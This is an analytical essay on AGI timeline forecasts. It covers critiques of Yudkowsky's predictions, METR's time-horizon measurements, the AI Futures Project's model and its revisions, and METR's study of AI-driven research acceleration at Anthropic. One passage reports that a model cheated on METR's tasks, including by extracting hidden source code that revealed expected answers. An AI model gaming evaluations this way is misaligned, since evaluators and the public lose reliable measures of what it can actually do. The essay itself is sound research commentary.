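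The fourth and fifth examples are arguments about AI risk that Garfinkel finds weak. They count against Yudkowsky's record only for readers who already agree with Garfinkel, and Garfinkel later said he might remove one of them. The sixth is that Yudkowsky had not publicly taken account of the others. The case therefore depends mostly on two failed predictions of dates, both from around the turn of the century. They are good evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about timing when he was young, but weaker evidence about his later estimate of how dangerous AI will be.

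### What his defenders answered

Several people objected that Yudkowsky had disavowed the early dates. He tells readers on his website to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. One defender compared Garfinkel's method to digging up somebody's school essays. Garfinkel replied that, unlike most people who write school essays, Yudkowsky had founded an institute to prevent the disaster he predicted and had spent years working there.

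Another reader pointed out that disavowing a prediction doesn't remove it from a person's record. That is true, but a mistake counts less against someone who has learned from it. Garfinkel could not find any text in which Yudkowsky explained what the nanotechnology mistake had taught him. The closest is a passage in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* about "a certain teenaged futurist" who in 1999 gave 2020 as the most realistic date for a self-improving AI and expected a nanotechnological war before 2015. Yudkowsky admits that his younger self was wrong and put no probabilities on his dates, as almost nobody did then. He praises his younger self for making the mistake plainly enough to notice it, and he refuses to argue that because he failed at nineteen, nobody else can do better. This is a real admission, but he doesn't explain why his reasoning about nanotechnology failed or why his reasoning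 about AI should succeed.

The same defender noted that Garfinkel left out the institute's warning that its forecast of 2005 to 2020 was "only a guess" and depended heavily on funding. The defender took Yudkowsky to be about 70% confident in the range. A well-calibrated forecaster misses three in ten such ranges, so a single miss would mean little. Yudkowsky's own post from January 2001 weakens this defence. He called 2025 ridiculously far beyond the expected date and told a correspondent with a mortgage that he could rely on it, which someone who saw a 30% chance of being wrong about 2020 would not do.

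The objection about selection is stronger. Garfinkel calls his examples cherry-picked and says a complete survey would give a better impression of Yudkowsky. On LessWrong, where Garfinkel had linked to the post, a reader asked why he would publish a sample he knew to be misleading. Garfinkel replied that choosing unfavourable examples is fair when someone is already highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes. He later added that he had picked the first cases that came to mind and should have told readers so.

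A sample chosen this way can show that someone made serious mistakes, but not how often they made them. It also can't support a comparison with other researchers unless someone searches their old writing just as thoroughly. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that such a search would favour people who had never claimed anything important. In his view, doing original work leads to a mixed record, and most researchers with no known mistakes have no track record to examine.

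Ngo also thought readers should use Yudkowsky to decide which ideas to take seriously and not worry much about his exact probabilities. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed because some decisions depend on those probabilities. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, a figure Shah had heard secondhand as Yudkowsky's, preventing a pandemic that would cause extinction matters in only one future in 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%. A charity choosing between the two causes would need to know which figure to believe.

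An argument can also be sound regardless of who makes it, so a reader who can follow Yudkowsky's reasoning about self-improving AI can judge each step and has little need for his 1999 predictions. Garfinkel agreed that people should read the arguments, and meant the record to matter only for claims they take on trust. This defence helps Yudkowsky little on timelines, because he has published hardly any reasoning that leads to a particular date, and anyone who adopts his view of the date therefore has to trust his judgment.

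### Saying "I don't know" while implying a date

When Yudkowsky attacked Open Philanthropy's timelines in December 2025, readers accused him of having an unstated timeline of his own. Two readers who tried to interpret him fairly reached estimates about ten years apart. One inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI able to destroy humanity, citing his bet with Caplan, a remark suggesting that young children might not live to see kindergarten, and his habit of attacking late dates far more often than early ones. This reader argued that if such AI came after 2037, Yudkowsky's implied dates would have been less accurate than the explicit ones he ridiculed. The other inferred a median of roughly 2040 from his 2021 concession that his behaviour implied one well before 2050.

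Yudkowsky's silence about early dates is poor evidence of what he believed. He said he had shaken his head at the title *AI 2027*, which he thought would damage its authors' credibility when 2027 came, but hadn't complained because he didn't expect it to have any effect. A member of the team replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have changed the title if he had asked.

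Yudkowsky answered the main charge by saying that when he tells someone their median is invalid, there is "a certain justice" in their asking which way it is wrong. He is right, because anyone who doesn't think AGI has a 50% chance of arriving before 2050 must think the chance is higher or lower, unless they assign no probability at all. One commenter suggested that he could have predicted only that, if AGI came late, it would not be for the reasons in Cotra's report. That prediction would have been more cautious but nearly impossible to check.

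Showing that a method is bad doesn't show whether its estimate is too early or too late, as Yudkowsky partly conceded in the 2021 essay. He argues for an earlier date from his own model of AI, which he has not published in a form that yields dates. His claim that the estimate was "too long" therefore has less visible support than the estimate itself.

The disagreement may also have been smaller than Yudkowsky's language suggested. One reader noted that Cotra's forecast gave transformative AI about a 25% chance of arriving by 2040, while Yudkowsky's would give it 50% if his median was 2040. Arrival by then would favour Yudkowsky by two to one, the same ratio as the Olympiad result, and later arrival would favour Cotra by three to two. The reader saw little difference between the forecasts and asked how one could be absurd and the other sensible.

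Yudkowsky's refusal to name a year is partly modest, and it fits his long-standing objection to turning feelings into numbers. But a modest forecaster who doesn't know the date would also hesitate to call another person's median crazy. On balance, the main effect of the refusal is to make his position hard to score. He suggests that 2050 is too late without saying by how much, so he gets credit whenever AGI looks closer than that, and nobody can say how far off he was if it arrives in 2029 or 2045.

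Yudkowsky's choice not to give probabilities for when AGI will arrive is also hard to reconcile with his praise for the teenager who was plainly wrong. In the same passage, he mocks people who avoid embarrassment by spreading their probabilities widely around a badly chosen median, but giving no probabilities is an even safer way to avoid it. He could fix this without predicting a particular year by giving his probability that AGI will arrive before 2035, much as he gave at least 16% for the Olympiad.

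## Estimates that extend measured trends

Unlike Yudkowsky, some forecasters show how they arrive at a year. They start from a quantity they can measure now, assume how it will grow, and calculate when it will reach a level they associate with AGI or with the automation of AI research. Since 2025 many have used the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

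### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. Before an update in November 2026, METR's collection had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which took people from a second to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each task is self-contained and has clear instructions, and a program can mark the result. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours. Where METR has no reliable times, an expert estimates the length.

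METR then has each AI model attempt each task several times and records every attempt as a success or a failure. Models usually do well on short tasks and badly on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results. In a March analysis of the assumptions behind the method, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to this one:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The length of the task is t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. A model with an h of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 has a 50% chance of completing a 12-hour task, an 80% chance of completing one of about 1.2 hours, and a 20% chance of completing one of about 120 hours. Its 50% horizon is about ten times as long as its 80% horizon, so forecasters who quote only one of them can give very different impressions.

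A 12-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, not by how long the model works. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do.

### The measured trend

The first four rows of this table come from January 2026, when METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228. The other rows are later estimates.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
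|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

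The doubling time depends on which models METR includes. It is 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023, and 89 days for those since 2024. Progress may be speeding up, but the later figures rest on fewer models. Changing the tasks alone cut the figure for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

The last row depends on how METR treats cheating. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than it had seen in any other public model it tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

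METR published a new version of its plot on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The accompanying report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to MIT Technology Review's account, relayed in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

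### How far the measurement can be trusted

The longest horizons are based on very few tasks. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in March it had no task longer than 30 hours. Its website later marked every measurement above 16 hours as unreliable. METR's David Rein said of the estimate for Opus 4.6, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it" (quoted in Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*).

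A few tasks can change a result a lot. Opus 4.6's horizon falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, almost entirely because the model did very well on a handful of machine learning problems. Better results on easy tasks can also lower the estimate. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours. A steeper curve then fitted the data better, and it reached 50% at a shorter task length.

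Horizons measured on software tasks are also a poor guide to other work. One of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the AI must operate a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. The author adds that some jobs aren't worth handing to an AI unless it succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR would need a much larger set of tasks to measure a horizon at that level. METR also likens its tasks to work given to a new hire or a freelancer, since an employee who already knew the project would finish sooner.

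The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make each horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but if every horizon is off by the same factor, the growth rate is still right. It would be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

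Doubling the length of a task also doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models made most of that easier progress between early 2023 and late 2024, so growth rates that include those years may make further progress look easier than it will be.

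Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, because the tasks are contrived and METR timed a small and biased sample of people. A biased sample would mostly affect the length of the horizons. The complaint about the tasks is more serious, and AI companies have now published some relevant figures. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Extrapolating METR's trend gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

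OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. If METR's curve fits these figures, and tasks in the two groups typically take three and six hours, the 50% horizon (the length of task that agents complete half the time) rose from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 17. This calculation is rough because it uses only two figures for each month, but it suggests that AI is quickly becoming able to do longer research tasks some of the time and only slowly becoming reliable at short ones. If so, a forecast that depends on reliable AI should be much later than one that depends on AI succeeding half the time.

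### From a trend to a date

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait for a longer horizon is:

Time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the target horizon divided by the present one. Suppose the present horizon is 16 hours and the target is 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. The target is 125 times as long, which takes just under seven doublings. That would take about 28 months if the horizon doubles every 4 months, and about 49 months if it doubles every 7. Counting from December 2026, the horizon would reach the target in April 2029 in the first case and January 2031 in the second.

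Growth might also be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less, n doublings take 40 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months in total, so seven doublings take about 21 months.

| Target horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | First doubling 4 months, each later one 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
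| 167 hours (a month of work) | 14 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 2,000 hours (a year) | 28 months | 49 months | 21 months |
| 20,000 hours (ten years) | 41 months | 72 months | 26 months |
| 2,000,000 hours (a thousand years) | 68 months | 119 months | 33 months |

In the last column, the wait can never exceed 40 months, whatever the target, because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero as the number of doublings grows. The horizon becomes infinite after 40 months even if the present horizon is one second. A forecaster who chooses this curve has therefore put an upper limit on the date before looking at any measured horizon. The limit is the first doubling time divided by the reduction, so it would be 80 months with a reduction of 5% and about 27 months with 15%.

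One argument for growth faster than steady doubling is that an AGI should be able to finish a task of any length that people can. Its time horizon might therefore be infinite, and steady doubling never reaches infinity. But this doesn't show when the doublings will start to speed up or by how much. METR's author points out that there is little data on this assumption, and that changing it alone can move the date in the AI Futures Project's later model from 2028 to 2050.

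The target is also hard to choose. Before the November update, METR's tasks didn't involve working with other people, as most months-long projects do. Its author asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's whole job alone. METR's measurements couldn't show which, because no task included a manager.

Extending the trend works better over short periods, and so far it has tended to give dates that are too late. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast had a median of 2052, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate because growth might have sped up (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, and she already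 thought her forecast was much too low.

### The model behind AI 2027

When the AI Futures Project released its scenario in April 2025, it also published a model for estimating when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do the coding in AI research thirty times as fast and as cheaply as people. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose their own inputs. A program then repeatedly drew random values from ranges around most of those inputs to produce a spread of dates.

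The simpler of its two methods extended METR's trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to steady doubling and a similar probability to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half, while Lifland thought it would need ten years. The forecasters also assumed that AI would speed up research along the way, which made the predicted arrival earlier.

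Lifland and Jurkovic preferred the other method, which began with the date when AI would match the best human's estimated score on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research problems. It then extended the time horizon as before and added the forecasters' estimates of how long AI would take to overcome several differences between test problems and real work, such as the size of the software involved.

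### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model and its code, much of it about the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, and for 2030 the formula gives a negative number with an imaginary part. Another person ran the program with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes and still got a median of 2035.

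Titotal accepted that a curve can be a good approximation for a few years even if it eventually breaks down, but such a curve needs support. The forecasters had argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks probably takes fewer new skills than going from one day to two. Titotal doubted that this holds for AI, which learns from examples, because there are far fewer examples of long projects. Near the end of the curve, the horizon also rises from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. This rise doesn't include any help from AI in the research, so it is hard to see what would cause it.

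The model also fitted past data poorly. Once it included the help from AI, the typical accelerating curve didn't match METR's earlier measurements at all, and the steady one matched them only loosely. Titotal ran the calculation backwards and found that it put AI progress in 2025 at 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress, one part of this, by only 3% to 30%. Titotal then fitted two accelerating curves of different shapes to METR's 11 data points. They fitted about equally well, but one gave an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months.

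The program used fixed values for two inputs. It started from a horizon of 15 minutes, although METR's estimates have wide error bars, and it made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The 10% mattered much more because it sets the month in which the horizon becomes infinite.

The write-up also described fitting an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores to find when AI would match the best human, but the code never used the result. Lifland and Jurkovic entered their own dates instead, and the date Jurkovic thought most likely fell outside the curve's 80% range. Titotal at first called the omission a falsehood but apologised after finding the forecasters' dates in one of the write-up's tables. A widely shared graph was also misleading because it appeared to show the model's forecast. Lifland confirmed that it had not been made with the model and was only meant to give a rough idea.

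### The replies

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They promised to correct the graph, withdrew one of their arguments for accelerating growth, and agreed that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They defended using judgement to set the score at which the RE-Bench curve levels off, because fitting the curve without judgement gave a maximum about half the score human solutions had already reached. They were right, since no sensible forecast could use such a maximum.

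They rejected the claim that the model was worthless. They said some inputs had to be judgements because nobody yet had data for every important influence on AI progress. They still considered a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly change the group's overall median, then corrected this to say it might.

One commenter objected that if a curve is very sensitive to its inputs, and the forecasters choose inputs that feel right, they might as well draw it by hand. Another thought the model was useful only for checking that the scenario didn't contradict known trends. Lifland admitted that his existing beliefs had probably influenced his inputs, but said the modelling had also changed people's minds and was a large part of why Kokotajlo had moved his estimate later, to 2028.

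The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the critique but thought titotal demanded too close a match with past data. He added that most claims about the future of AI would fail much sooner under the same scrutiny. He is probably right, but holding up better than other claims is no reason to believe the forecasters' dates.

Later measurements count against Jurkovic's version of the accelerating curve. By titotal's calculation, Jurkovic's middle estimates implied an 80% horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, but the longest METR had measured was a few hours. METR's long-run trend was too slow. At one doubling every seven months, an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in early 2025 would have grown to about an hour by spring 2026, but METR measured one of more than three hours that spring.

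### Revisions from April 2025 to August 2026

The figures below refer to two milestones, though news reports often describe these forecasts as one date that keeps moving. The later milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather give up its human software engineers than its AI. Some figures are results from the model, and others are a forecaster's own median, which also reflects factors the model leaves out.

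| Published | Milestone | Date | What the date is |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2027 or 2028 | Model medians with Lifland's and Jurkovic's inputs |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2032 | Model median with inputs from the forecasting company FutureSearch |
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2029 and 2030 | Model medians from the two methods with Lifland's new inputs |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 and early 2032 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians |
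| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 and mid-2030 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 and January 2030 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians |

The April 2025 model already gave dates from 2027 to 2032, depending on who chose the inputs. In December the group switched to a new model and a new milestone, so the later dates reflect those changes as well as any change of opinion since the summer.

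In April 2026 the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its dates earlier. It had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks and added results for new models, including Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

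By August the group had become less satisfied with time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists two huge weaknesses: nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, if any finite one does, and people disagree strongly about how much growth will accelerate. The group added two other ways to estimate the date, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

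They preferred the measure based on programmers' speed and explained it with a simple calculation. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made these programmers twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He thought this gain was doubling every five months and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. His published median in the same update, based on a fuller model and his overall judgement, was six months earlier.

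The simple calculation still depends heavily on the speed-up from AI that it starts with. A METR study found that AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought its method underestimated the speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them about 4 times as fast. With the other two inputs unchanged, starting from 1.2 gives a date of about May 2029, and 4 gives about September 2027.

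Lifland and colleagues found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be, because the same people chose the inputs for each method.

### Learning or lack of grounding

A forecaster whose dates always move in the same direction is reacting too slowly, because anyone could predict the next revision. The group's record as a whole doesn't show this pattern, since its dates moved later during 2025. But every revision in 2026 has moved them earlier, including one in November that used a measurement from inside Anthropic.

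The revisions also responded to events. The group compared events with the *AI 2027* scenario and estimated in April 2026 that they were moving about 65% as fast. By August its estimate was 70% to 90%. A forecast that never changed while AI advanced faster than expected would be less connected to the evidence.

But part of the movement came from judgement. In the simple formula, lowering the target horizon from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, that brings the date forward by about six months, but Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in that update. He lowered the target in reaction to a new model, and nobody had measured what horizon an Automated Coder needs.

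The size of the change is harder to justify than its direction. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave the Automated Coder about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2029. By August 2026 he gave it a 90% chance, or nine-to-one odds, of arriving by April 2030. To justify that shift, the news from those eight months would have to be roughly eight times as likely if the Automated Coder was coming by April 2030 as if it wasn't. Some of the evidence was strong. By February, nine months after its release, Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year. But the time horizons, which the group in April still considered the best single piece of evidence, had become so imprecise that METR couldn't say whether Opus 4.6's was 5 hours or 66.

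Lifland used the same model and saw the same news, but in August he still gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive before October 2070. His median was 26 months later than Kokotajlo's, and Brendan Halstead's, at January 2029, was about halfway between them. Their forecasts differ because each of them had to judge some of the model's inputs. All three were persuaded by the measurements that AI was quickly getting better at coding, but the measurements didn't show how much better it had to get to become an Automated Coder.

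## Measurements of how far AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project's dates depend heavily on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and in August 2026 its forecasters had to rely largely on their own judgment of this. Researchers have tried to measure the speedup by estimating how much of one company's rate of progress comes from AI, and by running experiments in which programmers or AI agents carry out chosen tasks. The most thorough study of a company came out in November 2026 and led many people to expect AGI sooner.

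### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR, the group that measures time horizons, had staff working with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It published the findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to METR's summary, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the data included test scores for unreleased models, computing used in training, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items that it considered too sensitive.

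METR asked whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI. It thought a large acceleration would be surprising on general grounds, because research tends to yield less as it advances and progress depends on steadily increasing computing power. To accelerate that much, a company would probably need a remarkable increase in something else.

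The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models evaluated on different tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR estimates that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff came to this view, though they still disagreed about parts of it. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and a clear way to mark the result.

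The figure of 1.9 is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5, because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that a single jump with Claude Mythos, and no other change of speed, could explain the scores of the public models alone. Three unreleased models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and Mowshowitz thinks their scores rule out that explanation.

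### Why the index may mislead

An acceleration of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models gained points on the index nearly twice as fast as before, but nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as one near the bottom. If points have become easier to gain, the index will show an acceleration even if research has not sped up.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the tests, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. That drop fits METR's warning that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. A company that starts slowly and then catches up with its rivals will seem to accelerate more than the field as a whole.

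A new training method can also make scores rise faster without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compares reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with other models. It finds that scores rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models on three measures, but it finds no acceleration on a fourth. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eleven months into the period that METR compares with the present.

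An invented example shows how this could distort the comparison. Suppose Anthropic's models improved by 1 point a month until February 2025 and by 2.5 points a month ever since. The average from March 2024 to October 2025 would be about 1.6 points a month, so the present rate would look 1.5 times as fast as before, although it hadn't changed for 20 months. The example leaves out a one-off jump that Epoch AI also found when reasoning models appeared, which would raise the earlier average and shrink the effect. The distortion therefore can't explain all of METR's 1.9, but it could explain a good part of it.

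Another weakness is that the index uses tests that a computer program or a language model can mark, which are the kind of task AI companies find easiest to train models on. In the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define. If so, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at marked tests without getting better any faster at choosing a good research question.

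METR also lists reasons its estimate may be too low. Some growth rates had risen further shortly before the study ended, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful a new model was in practice. Further automation could also speed up progress again.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR could not compare Anthropic with an identical company that did not use AI, so it had to consider other possible causes of the acceleration. It was confident that the computing power used in training was not growing faster than before. Increased computing power contributed to progress in both periods, but growth at a steady rate doesn't explain why progress sped up.

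METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the present acceleration. It thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. The 80% is the least certain of the study's main figures, and readers can't check how METR arrived at it.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees gave far higher estimates of how much AI helped them. Those using the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive, double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because a gain for one employee is not an equal gain for the company.

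A twelvefold gain on part of a project can speed up the whole project much less. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work twelve times as fast and leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half, of its former time, so it runs about twice as fast. It would run 1.2 times as fast if AI sped up 20% of the work by the same factor, and nearly six times as fast if AI sped up 90%. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but they would also be compatible with very different ones.

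Respondents to other surveys have reported smaller gains. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew from earlier research how badly people judge such gains.

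Also in May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the broad questions and the way Anthropic framed them.

Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that its typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

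### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether the findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed material. METR writes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including findings about what might hold back further progress.

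The public version therefore relies heavily on the index, although METR also used other evidence to reach its conclusion. Because the main grounds for the estimate of twofold progress are not public, readers cannot confirm or refute it by assessing the index alone. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. It adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so another group with the same data might have chosen a different figure.

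Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he defended the cuts, saying that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

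The second reason is serious, but the same secrecy also lets a company control what outsiders learn about it. In its public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version.

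METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. It reviewed the report's section on automated research and agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. After reading the November study, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought Anthropic had also crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

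Anthropic invited METR in while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so readers have reason to ask who paid. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR also contradicted the August report, which is some evidence of its independence.

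### Experiments with programmers

Randomized experiments can identify causes more directly than a study of one company. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects. They supplied 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

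Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints a summary by Joel Becker and colleagues of their trial of AI coding tools. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, but it increased that time by 19%. Afterward, they still believed AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning researchers 38%.

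Before the programmers knew whether they could use AI on a task, they estimated how long it would take, which gave METR an unbiased figure to compare with the actual time. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes the design as careful but identifies one unavoidable flaw, that everyone knew when they were using AI.

The trial tested tools from early 2025 on people who already knew their projects very well, so it doesn't prove that AI fails to help programmers in general, though it is often cited as proof. Its more lasting result is that the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. The report that Anthropic's staff feel twelve times as productive also relies on self-assessment, which could be wrong in the same way.

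METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools in late 2025 and published the results in February:

| Trial | Programmers | Effect of AI on time taken | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Original group | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025 | Members of the original group who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025 | New recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

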